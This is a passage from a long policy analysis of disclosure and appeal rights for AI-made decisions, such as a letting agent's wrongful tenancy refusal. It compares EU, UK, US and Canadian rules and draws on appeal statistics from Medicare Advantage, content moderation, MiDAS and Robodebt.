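The argument for disclosure is strongest where silence leaves people with a false belief. The Rotterdam School of Management reports that when a company didn't mention who had made a decision, customers assumed that a human had. A tenant may likewise think that somebody read their application and rejected them. The agency knows that nobody did, and it benefits from the mistake because a refusal seems less worth disputing if a person considered it. Ordinary honesty requires correcting that belief, even if no tenant would react to the correction.

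The argument from respect doesn't settle which facts a company must disclose, however. A tired employee may be a worse judge than an AI agent, yet nobody expects a decision letter to mention that the employee was tired. A reasonable answer is that companies owe people the facts that affect what they can do next, such as whether any person has considered their side yet. The effects of disclosure also still matter. If a label leads readers to think that a true report is false, it replaces one false belief with another, and its author can hardly defend it as a way to inform them. Respect is therefore a stronger reason to tell the tenant who made the decision than to put a bare "AI" label on an accurate article.

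### Notices about decisions

Unlike a content label, which succeeds if people judge the content better, a decision notice succeeds if people with grounds for complaint ask for reasons or appeal. Almost none of the research above measures whether they do.

The nearest evidence comes from surveys and experiments on how people react to algorithmic decisions. In RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, respondents were slightly more likely to turn to legal processes when an algorithm, rather than a human, had made a problematic decision. By contrast, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. Bigman and colleagues worry that this could weaken collective action against discrimination. The findings don't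 strictly conflict, since someone can be willing to challenge a decision while blaming the company less for it, but together they don't show whether a notice would lead to more appeals or fewer.

A notice may also upset refused applicants less than companies fear. In the eleven studies reported in *Thumbs Up or Down*, customers reacted less positively to being accepted by an algorithm than by a person. The difference was smaller for refusals, apparently because people find it easy to blame a refusal on something outside themselves, whether a person or an algorithm decides. That is reassuring for the agency but less so for the tenant, who may blame a refusal on a careless algorithm or landlord and do nothing about it.

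The other information in a notice probably matters more than the word "AI". *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists three failures that directly stop people contesting an algorithmic decision: no notice of the decision, an inadequate explanation, and too little information about how to appeal. In a survey by Myers West, described in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), some social media users who didn't appeal against the removal of their posts said they hadn't known how.

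A letting agency could test this cheaply. It could email every refused applicant to say that an AI agent had made the decision and that they could ask for a review, as the law may require anyway. Half of the emails, chosen at random, would also give the details of any debt and the basis for the match. If 5% of applicants asked for a review after the shorter email and 10% after the longer one, about 430 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agency with 2,000 applications a year, most of them unsuccessful, could finish within a year. Staff should also check a random sample of refusals that nobody disputed, because the number of review requests would not show whether the people who asked were the ones wrongly refused.

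## What an appeal must contain

When the refused tenant replies to the agency's email, they could be asking for a correction to its records, a person to review the file, a new decision, or compensation. These requests follow different legal routes, and a tenant can succeed with one and still not get the flat.

### Five routes

Correcting the data doesn't necessarily change the decision. Under the GDPR, the tenant can require the agency to correct inaccurate personal data, and the agency must normally inform anyone to whom it disclosed the data. The agency could delete the debt from the tenant's file and the refusal could still stand. Correction is also of little use against judgments such as scores. The law the Colorado General Assembly passed doesn't require deployers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A tenant in Denver could correct the false statement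 that they owe the money, but could not demand a higher credit score.

Human intervention means a person examines a decision that software took alone. Reconsideration means the same organisation takes the decision again, with or without a person involved. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the state's rules defined reconsideration after a correction as repeating the decision-making process with the right data. That would be enough for the tenant, because rule A no longer applies once the debt has gone. It would not help an applicant whose data was accurate but misleading, such as someone whose income fell for six months during parental leave.

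External review takes the dispute to a body independent of the organisation that made the decision. Letting agents in England must belong to an approved redress scheme, which can order them to pay compensation. The scheme normally expects the tenant to give the agent up to eight weeks to resolve the complaint first. A data protection authority is also independent, but it decides whether the agency broke data protection law, not who should have had the flat. A court can issue a binding judgment and award damages, but a claim is usually the slowest and most expensive route.

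Kerry Thornhill's comment on the Colorado rules, published by Contestability, gives an example of why a right to correct records isn't enough on its own. An employer rejects an applicant because its records show four months of relevant experience and it requires twelve. A right to correction helps only if the record is wrong, but the applicant might instead argue that the employer misapplied the requirement or drew the wrong inference from the record.

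### Involvement before a decision and intervention after it

Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires an organisation that makes significant, solely automated decisions to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance updated in March, distinguishes this intervention from human involvement. Intervention happens after the decision, when the affected person asks for it, whereas involvement happens while the organisation is deciding and, if it is meaningful, means the decision is not solely automated.

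Spot checks don't satisfy Article 22C, because the affected person doesn't start them. If a letting agency had an employee check every twentieth refusal, it would still have to review a tenant's case on request.

As with decision notices, the tenant gets less protection if a human made the mistake. Article 22C would give the tenant no right to human intervention if an employee had properly considered the application. The tenant could still demand a correction or complain, but a sensible agency would offer the same appeal in both cases.

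Colorado is less likely to leave that gap. Its attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). If a deployer reviewed a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person before or while deciding, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. To rebut this, the recruiters Staney writes about would need evidence of what else they looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. A letting agency whose employee had read "same person" before refusing the tenant would probably face the same presumption, and so would have to offer a review.

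### Eight models

The first four laws cover decisions by private companies, and the GDPR and its UK version also cover public bodies.

| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | UK GDPR, Article 22C | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal? | Person subject to a solely automated decision based on contract or consent | Person subject to a significant, solely automated decision | Consumer, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Consumer with an adverse outcome that the system materially influenced |
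| By when? | No time limit in the article | No time limit in the article | No time limit in the appeal rule | No time limit in the statute |
| To whom? | The organisation | The organisation | A reviewer the business designates | A reviewer the deployer designates |
| With what evidence? | The person's point of view | Representations, including new information | Anything the consumer supplies in support | Relevant primary evidence that is available |
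| Can the reviewer change the result? | Implied by the right to contest | Yes, according to the ICO | Yes | Yes |
| When is an answer due? | One month, plus two if necessary | One month, plus two in some cases | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | No deadline in the statute; 45 days in the August draft |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It applies when the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, but not when a law authorises the decision. The article sets no standard for the reviewer, and its wording leaves open whether one conversation with an employee could satisfy all three rights. These rights are safeguards for lawful automated decisions, so if the letting agency had no valid exception, the tenant's better argument is that the agency was not allowed to automate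 the refusal.

Under the regulations of the CPPA (2026), California's privacy regulator, a business must let people opt out of automated decisions unless it lets them appeal to a qualified human. A business can therefore comply without offering an appeal. An opt-out helps somebody who distrusts the system before it decides, but an appeal is much more useful to a tenant who learns of a problem only from the refusal. If the tenant opts out at that point, the business must stop processing their data with the system within 15 business days, but the opt-out rule doesn't require it to reopen the refusal.

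Under California's rules, an employer needn't offer an opt-out or an appeal for a hiring decision if it uses the system only to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. In that case, a rejected applicant can ask how the system processed their data and what output it produced, but has no right under the rules to raise a mistake with a human.

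Colorado's statute has the best definition of a reviewer. The reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant, available primary evidence, understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and not default to that output. But the deployer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed factors for judging what is reasonable, such as the harm, whether it could be undone, the deployer's size and the cost of the review, and put the burden of proof on the deployer. It also presumed that providing a review was reasonable if the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

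The draft's examples of such a denial involved a management company that refused to renew a tenant's lease. The refused applicant in the hypothetical case has a weaker claim, since they may still have a home and can apply for another. An example about a shop's credit card is more worrying, because the reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's score was too low, but doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. If another person's debt had lowered the score, the reviewer would miss the error. Deployers should check these details against the adopted rules, which may differ.

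The other four models cover online platforms, platform workers and two federal governments.

| | Digital Services Act (EU) | Platform Work Directive (EU) | M-25-21 (US) | Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal? | User of an online platform, or somebody who reported content | Platform worker, including the self-employed | Person affected by a federal agency's high-impact AI | Person subject to a federal administrative decision |
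| By when? | At least six months after the decision | Left to national law | Left to the agency | Depends on existing procedures |
| To whom? | The platform, then an independent body | The platform | A human at the agency | Whoever already hears such appeals |
| With what evidence? | The grounds and evidence in the complaint | Left open | Left open | Depends on existing procedures |
| Can the reviewer change the result? | The platform can; the independent body can't bind it | Yes, and the platform must compensate if it can't put things right | Not specified | Depends on existing procedures |
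| When is an answer due? | Promptly from the platform; normally 90 days from the independent body | Two weeks | No fixed deadline | Depends on existing procedures |

Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act cover decisions such as removing a post or closing an account. If a property website suspended the tenant's account because an AI agent took it for a fake, the tenant could complain free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. If it rejects the complaint, the tenant can go to a certified out-of-court body. That body can't impose a settlement, which is a serious weakness, but the fee rules favour the tenant. If the platform loses, it pays the body's fees and the tenant's reasonable expenses. If the tenant loses, they owe the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Platforms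 run by small and micro businesses are exempt from both articles.

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The practice for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber would therefore be unlawful even if a review followed. Under Article 11, the worker can also demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it or pay adequate compensation, and take steps to avoid similar decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Workers in a country that missed the deadline may have difficulty enforcing them, since a directive doesn't directly bind a private company.

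The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, without unnecessary paperwork. Officials can waive this requirement for particular systems. The memorandum also dropped its predecessor's separate requirement to notify people harmed by such AI decisions.

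Canada's directive mostly relies on existing procedures. A federal department must tell people what recourse is available, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels. How much this helps depends on the area of law. For example, somebody refused a visitor visa generally has no appeal and must ask the Federal Court to review the decision.

### The parts of a workable appeal

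None of these models contains everything the tenant needs, but most of the parts exist somewhere.

An organisation should explain how to appeal when it communicates a refusal, as the ICO recommends. Colorado's August draft required a direct link to the request form and a second method of contact, and people had to be able to submit the request without creating a new account. The request must also reach a person, because the agent that refused the tenant may refuse them again.

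The tenant then needs access to enough of the record to identify the mistake, and the reviewer needs all the facts the agent used. Under Colorado's draft, people could request every piece of their personal data behind the decision, including scores and inferences. If a deployer got the data from somebody else and had no documents to support it, the person's word was enough to establish that it was inaccurate. This rule was sensible because people can rarely produce a document showing that they don't owe a debt.

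The reviewer should be someone who did not take the original decision and can reverse it. Even when an AI agent took the decision, the manager who chose the agent or wrote its instructions has a reason to defend it. Colorado's draft called for a reviewer whom senior managers could not steer or punish. At a letting agency with eight staff, the reviewer might be the employee who shows people round the flats, provided they have some training and the owner agrees to accept their decision.

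If the harm would be hard to undo, the organisation should suspend the decision's effect until the reviewer has answered. Colorado's draft required this "where possible" without explaining what it would involve. An organisation that closed an account would have to reopen it. If it refused an application, such as one for a flat, it can only keep the flat available during the appeal. The organisation must also consider how suspension would affect other people. A bank that suspects fraud might keep one payment frozen during the appeal but let the customer pay their rent from the rest of the account.

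The answer to an appeal should give reasons that address the tenant's evidence. Under the August draft, the deployer had to state the result, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons, and could not just repeat a general description of how the system works. It also had to record who did the review, when, and what evidence they had, which makes it much harder to pass off a two-second click as a review.

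A successful appeal should lead to a remedy, but the data protection and American rules describe remedies only vaguely. The obvious remedy is to reverse the decision, but the Platform Work Directive rightly requires compensation when reversal comes too late.

Finally, the organisation should look for the same error in other cases. The Platform Work Directive requires steps to prevent the error from recurring. The ICO recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. Both mainly address future decisions. If the agent matched debts by name alone for a year, the agency should also reopen the refusals it has already sent, including those that nobody disputed.

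### The tenant's appeal, with dates

Suppose the agent refuses the application on Monday 11 January 2027 and the tenant appeals the next morning. Another applicant is ready to sign for the flat on Friday 15 January. The table applies each model's deadline to those dates, although some of these laws would not cover this tenant.

| Rule | Answer due by |
|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | 26 January |
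| GDPR and UK GDPR | 12 February, or 12 April if extended |
| Colorado, August draft | 26 February |
| California | 26 February, or 12 April if extended |

Under every rule, the agency could meet its deadline and still answer too late to change the outcome. A fixed number of days doesn't suit every decision, because some become permanent sooner than others. A month may be reasonable for a disputed insurance premium, but an appeal about a flat must be decided before somebody else moves in.

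A workable appeal could go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January, 10:02 | The agent emails the refusal, with reasons and instructions for appealing. The email promises that the agency will not let Flat 12 to anybody else before 17:00 on Wednesday. |
| Tuesday 12 January, 08:40 | The tenant replies that they have never owed £2,300. |
| Tuesday, 09:30 | An employee confirms receipt, names the reviewer and extends the hold until the reviewer has answered. |
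| Tuesday, 11:00 | The reviewer compares the application form with the log entry for the debt and finds two different dates of birth. |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The reviewer removes the debt, applies the rest of the letting policy and reverses the refusal. |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The agency tells the tenant that it matched the debt by name, that the debtor's date of birth is different, and that the tenant is again eligible for the flat. |
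| Wednesday 13 January | The landlord chooses among the eligible applicants. The agency corrects its records and informs anyone to whom it sent the wrong data. |
| Friday 22 January | The agency finishes checking a year of debt matches for differing dates of birth and contacts the people affected. |

The reversal puts the tenant where they would have been without the mistake, so the landlord may still prefer another eligible applicant.

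The wrongful refusal is harder to put right if the tenant first reads the email on Monday 18 January. By then the hold has expired and someone else has signed a lease in good faith, on the Friday, so the agency can't fairly take the flat back. It can offer the tenant the next comparable flat before advertising it, repay costs such as extra nights in temporary accommodation, and confirm in writing that the refusal was a mistake. Compensation for losing the flat is harder to calculate. If four applicants would have been eligible and the landlord had no preference, the tenant lost a one in four chance of getting it. The tenant can also claim damages under the GDPR for harm caused by a breach, including non-financial harm, but must prove both the breach and the harm.

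A provisional refusal would avoid much of this. The agency would tell the tenant on Monday that it intended to refuse them because of the debt, and make the final decision on Wednesday. In America, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires something similar of employers. Before rejecting somebody because of a background report from an outside company, they must send that person a copy and a summary of their rights. Landlords have no such duty and can notify applicants afterwards. The tenant would still have to read the message in time, so the agency should send a text as well as an email.

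### Cost, gaming and delay

Businesses object to the cost of human review. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw complained in October that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final version. The request for more time is fair, because businesses got about six weeks. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's, so companies that operate in both states must prepare two procedures at once. But Crenshaw did not ask Colorado to drop human review. If the state preferred to phase in the duties, the Chamber wanted the highest-impact ones, such as human review, to come first.

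For a letting agency, the reviews themselves should be cheap. Suppose it refuses 1,800 of its 2,000 applicants a year, one in ten of those 1,800 appeals, and each review takes half an hour. That is 90 hours of work, or £1,800 at £20 an hour. Clear explanations may reduce the number of appeals, since the ICO warns that unclear explanations can lead people to exercise their rights unnecessarily.

Keeping flats empty costs more. At a rent of £1,150 a month, a landlord loses about £38 for each day a flat is empty, so 180 holds of two days would cost up to £13,600. The actual cost would probably be much lower, because two appeals about the same flat need only one hold and few new tenants move in within two days. Still, landlords would bear most of the cost of the agency's mistakes, so they have reason to ask the agency to pay it.

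Applicants may dispute debts they really owe, to delay the letting or in the hope that a busy reviewer gives in. A false denial gains them little if the reviewer can check the date of birth in minutes and the hold ends when the reviewer answers. The agency could also limit holds to appeals that identify a specific error. The GDPR already lets organisations refuse requests that they can show are manifestly unfounded, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

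A related fear is that explanations will teach people how to beat the system. An applicant who learns rule A and pays off a debt to pass has done what the rule was meant to encourage, but a fraudster who learns which detail exposed a forged bank statement will make a better forgery next time. Where an explanation would help forgers, the agency could show the evidence to the reviewer and tell the applicant only enough to respond, such as which month's statement it doubts.

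Delay also harms people who have done nothing wrong. While the agency holds Flat 12, the next applicant may have to leave their current home and doesn't know whether to keep looking. This justifies keeping holds short and telling other applicants about them, but not refusing holds altogether. Waiting two days is usually a smaller harm than losing a home because of a stranger's debt, and the next applicant may need a hold themselves when they apply for another flat.

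## Whether human appeals correct errors

Reviewers can correct only the mistakes that people dispute. Suppose AI agents wrongly refuse 5,000 applications in a year. If 10% of those applicants appeal, reviewers see 500 of the mistakes. If they correct 80% of these, or 400, the other 4,600 wrong refusals still stand.

Let N be the number of refusals, e the share that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and c the share of those appeals that lead to a correction. The number of refusals that stay wrong is:

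eN(1 − ac)

The share of errors corrected is the share appealed multiplied by the share of those that reviewers correct, so good reviewers achieve little when few people appeal. In this example, perfect reviewers would still leave 4,500 mistakes, and doubling the share of people who appeal would leave 4,200. Cutting the agent's error rate from 5% to 4% would leave 3,680, with the same appeal and correction rates.

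The formula omits the errors that reviewers introduce. If 1,000 people whom the agent rightly refused also appeal, and reviewers wrongly approve 5% of them, the appeals create 50 new errors while correcting 400.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Organisations seldom publish e, a or c. They more often publish the share of appeals that succeed, which readers easily mistake for the share of decisions that were wrong. In every case in the table, 5,000 of the agent's 100,000 refusals are wrong, 500 of the wrongly refused people appeal, and reviewers never reverse a correct refusal.

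| Rightly refused people who appeal | All appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 400 | 67% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 400 | 27% | 5% |
| 4,500 | 5,000 | 400 | 8% | 5% |

The reversal rate falls as the number of hopeless appeals rises, although the agent is equally inaccurate in every row. A company could therefore improve its rate by making appeals so easy that people with no case file them.

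Appeal data put limits on the error rate among refusals. If people appeal a share A of all refusals, reviewers reverse a share r of those, and the reviewers are always right, then the error rate is between A × r and 1 − A(1 − r). When A is small, this range is too wide to be much help.

### Medicare Advantage

The best real figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a version of the public scheme for older and disabled people, and require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before some treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those. That is about 380,000 full or partial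 reversals, and nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million or so denials.

The formula above puts the share of denials that were wrong between 9% and 98%. Even the lower limit is doubtful because, as KFF notes, an insurer may reverse a denial after receiving a document missing from the original request. The figures also aren't broken down by type of treatment or by whether AI was involved. Comparisons between insurers are just as hard to interpret. Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser 51.0%, but only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials were appealed. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, reviewers overturned 28.7% of appealed denials in 2022.

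Measuring the error rate requires examining denials that nobody disputed. For its 2022 report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the HHS Office of Inspector General randomly sampled denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts and, where medical judgment was necessary, physicians checked 247 of them against Medicare's coverage rules. An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met the rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

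In the audit's sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that was appealed, so c was 100%. But across all 15 insurers that week, the auditors estimated 1,631 wrong denials, of which the insurers reversed only 343, or about 21%, within three months. Most of the rest presumably stood because the patients never appealed. The 21% is rough because it rests on a handful of cases.

One comparison suggests that many reversals don't correct a mistake. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. The auditors found that only 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed. New documents could explain much of the difference, although the auditors stopped counting after three months and their estimate is imprecise.

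The audit is now seven years out of date, and its standard is open to dispute. Some insurers applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and the official guidance was too vague for the auditors to tell whether this was allowed. But the audit measures the error rate directly, which appeal statistics cannot do.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Reports of a health insurance algorithm with a "90% error rate" make this mistake. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other patients claim that the insurer let a program called nH Predict decide in place of doctors. The program estimates how much care a patient needs by comparing them with similar patients.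 The insurer replied in 2023, in a statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps inform families and providers about the care a patient may need.

The 90% figure comes from the patients' complaint and refers to the share of challenged denials that the insurer reversed. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, appeals reversed about 2 denials in every 1,000, and we don't know how many of the other 998 were mistakes.

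According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the patients also allege that winning an appeal often achieved nothing because the insurer immediately issued a new denial. They further allege that the insurer paid the few claims that got close to the end of its four-stage appeal process, so that no patient could complete it and go to court. Patients must normally finish that process before suing, but the judge excused them from this requirement because the process would be futile if their allegations were true, as he had to assume at this stage. He dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that the insurer broke its contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions.

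In March the court's *Order* (2026) required the insurer to disclose how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and how the insurer's AI Review Board oversaw it, but not its source code. The insurer must also hand over documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. Potter reports that an internal target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If that is correct, employees had little freedom to disagree with the prediction.

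The court has not decided whether the tool made coverage decisions. Under its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that the parties are still arguing about which defences the insurer may use.

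### Appeals against online platforms

Europe's figures on content moderation cover far more decisions. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million appealed decisions in the second half of 2025. Platforms report these figures themselves, and a few very large companies dominate the total.

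Independent bodies disagree with platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, overturned 59% of the 2,907 decisions it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It decided another 7,378 disputes in the user's favour by default, without reviewing the content, because the platform had not supplied it. Counting those default decisions would raise the reversal rate to 88%.

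The figures on suspended accounts are the most relevant to agents that cut people off from a service, but they are also the least reliable. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it examined. It received more than 5,000 eligible requests but could examine fewer than 150, because platforms failed to supply the material for the rest. Platforms may well have supplied evidence mainly in the cases where it was good.

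A favourable ruling doesn't always correct the error either. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide, and platforms can ignore its decisions. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the centre said that harmful content was still online in the vast majority of cases where it had found a breach of the platform's rules. In the formula, c must therefore count only corrections that were carried out, which can be far fewer than the appeals people won.

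### MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Three government systems show what happens when an organisation relies on individuals to report its mistakes. None of them was an AI agent.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that accused claimants of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of guilt. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, on top of repayment. When the agency reviewed the accusations, it found that 85% of the 40,195 MiDAS made alone were wrong, as Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. MiDAS made another 22,589 accusations with some human involvement, and 44% of those were still wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the lower error rate may not be due to their involvement.

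Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients declared each fortnight with one twenty-sixth of the annual income on their tax records. Suppose somebody earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then nothing in the second half while on benefits. The scheme would calculate their income as A$500 every fortnight, and treat that sum as undeclared in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Officials had usually checked such discrepancies with employers, but under the scheme recipients had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

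Some recipients appealed and won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged those rulings nor changed its method, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn of them. Averaging continued until November 2019, so for over two years appeals corrected individual debts while the scheme kept producing the same error.

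An appeal can't correct a bad rule if the reviewer has to apply it. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that many repay all their childcare benefits because of small mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a risk model that used nationality as a factor selected applications for checking, and says the officials who checked them received no explanation of the score. Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment, so an independent judge could study a parent's file carefully and still uphold the demand.

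Some of this also applies to AI agents. An agent can refuse thousands of people before anyone notices a fault, and leave each of them to gather evidence that the organisation could have obtained more easily. People who think the system is always right, or who never read the notice, won't appeal against its decisions.

AI agents may make a different pattern of mistakes from earlier automated systems. Robodebt applied one formula to everybody, so a single ruling was enough to identify nearly all the affected debts. An agent can treat two similar cases differently, which makes a fault harder to recognise and other instances of it harder to find. But an agent can also read a tenant's explanation or ask for a missing payslip, which MiDAS could not do. Any resulting drop in the error rate depends on whether the organisation tells the agent to ask for missing information.

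### Why a human?

The argument for a human reviewer has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

An appeal can catch an error that the machine would repeat if the second check is independent of the first, whether or not a person does it. In the tenancy case, a person who compares the dates of birth will catch the error, but a few lines of ordinary software could do the same. Automation bias also makes human reviewers less independent than they appear.

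The case for human review is stronger when the rules don't fit the facts. Suppose the debt really is in the tenant's name, but only because a violent former partner forged the tenant's signature on the loan. The agency's rules have no exception for this, and most people would see that they need one. A reviewer can help only if the organisation lets them depart from the policy, and the Dutch courts thought the reviewers there could not. A model can also recognise an unusual case, but most organisations would be unwise to let it invent exceptions unsupervised.

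Giving reasons to another person also has value. Psychologists have found that people accept bad outcomes more readily when someone has listened to them and treated them fairly. This benefit is real but can mislead, because a friendly conversation with an employee who can't change the result would leave a tenant more satisfied but just as badly off.

A person should have to answer for the decision, because a machine can't be fired or questioned in court. That person need not review each appeal. A named director who must defend the whole system has more power to fix it than a clerk with forty files. Australia's Robodebt scheme employed many clerks, and they did not fix it.

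### A right to a good machine decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He concludes that such a right can't be justified in general by accuracy, people's interests in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, or harm to wider society. Where machines are technically suited to the task, he would usually give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

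Calibration usually means that predictions match results across a group. If a system gives 100 applicants a 20% risk of falling behind with the rent, about 20 of them should fall behind. This is useful, but it wouldn't protect the refused tenant, because the system could be right about the group even if one person's score rested on a stranger's debt. Huq could reply that a good machine decision also requires accurate data about each individual. But the organisation often can't know that the data are wrong until the individual says so, so it would still need some kind of appeal.

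Recent evidence makes his position harder to dismiss. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a legal problem that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. That is a large advantage for appeals about whether an agency applied its own rules. But the facts in the problem were already settled, and people often appeal because the facts are in dispute. Their *Judge AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o ignored sympathetic details about a defendant that had swayed human judges. Ignoring such details makes decisions more consistent, but it would hurt the tenant with the forged loan.

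AI can also be better at collecting the facts. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) randomly assigned some 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job a month later. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI, but they were not disputing a refusal, so their preference may not extend to appeals.

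In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue that American law should let people challenge significant AI decisions, and they look for models in the procedures people already use to dispute decisions by companies. They compare these procedures by how precisely the law specifies the steps and whether it sets a substantive standard for deciding who is right. The GDPR's right to contest is vague on both counts. American law on credit card errors is much more precise. A cardholder who disputes a charge in time can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within 90 days.

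That comparison makes the choice between Huq's position and its opposite less important. This law helps cardholders mainly because they keep the money during the dispute and the company has to investigate. Whether a person or a program checks the receipt matters less. A right to contest that includes both protections could let a machine do the first review. Without them, the tenant might be no better off even if a human reviewed the decision.

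### A machine first and a human last

The biggest weakness of appeals is that so few people make them. A second system would address this by checking every refusal, whether or not anybody complains, and passing the doubtful ones to a person.

If this system checked the original 100,000 refusals and flagged 70% of the 5,000 mistaken ones and 3% of the 95,000 correct ones, staff would receive 6,350 files. If they corrected 80% of the mistakes in those files, they would fix 2,800 refusals, seven times as many as the appeals did. At half an hour per file, the work would take 3,175 hours.

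The result depends on how the second system differs from the first. If it runs on the same model, uses the same faulty summary and flags only 10% of the mistakes, staff will correct 400 mistakes, no more than before. A provider should give the second system the original documents and, ideally, a different method, such as fixed rules for comparing names and dates.

Using a machine to screen appeals is riskier, because a tenant's appeal may never reach a person. A sensible rule would let the machine grant an appeal but never reject one. If it finds an error, such as a wrong date of birth, it can grant the appeal immediately. If it finds no error, a person should read the file and form a view before seeing the machine's conclusion. Reviewers would then deal mainly with hard cases, where they can add the most. The organisation must also check whether the machine grants appeals too readily, since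 fraudsters will soon learn how to get appeals through.

### Matching the process to the stakes

American courts decide how much process a person is owed by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Supreme Court had to decide whether the government owed George Eldridge a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. It weighed the importance of what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government and the public. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough. Six years earlier, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

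The parties in *Eldridge* also disputed the reversal rate, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on the cases counted. The Court warned that statistics alone rarely show whether a process is fair.

The test binds governments and not letting agencies, but its logic works for both. A review is worth its cost, k, if the chance that it corrects a mistake, p, times the resulting loss to the person, L, is larger:

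p × L > k

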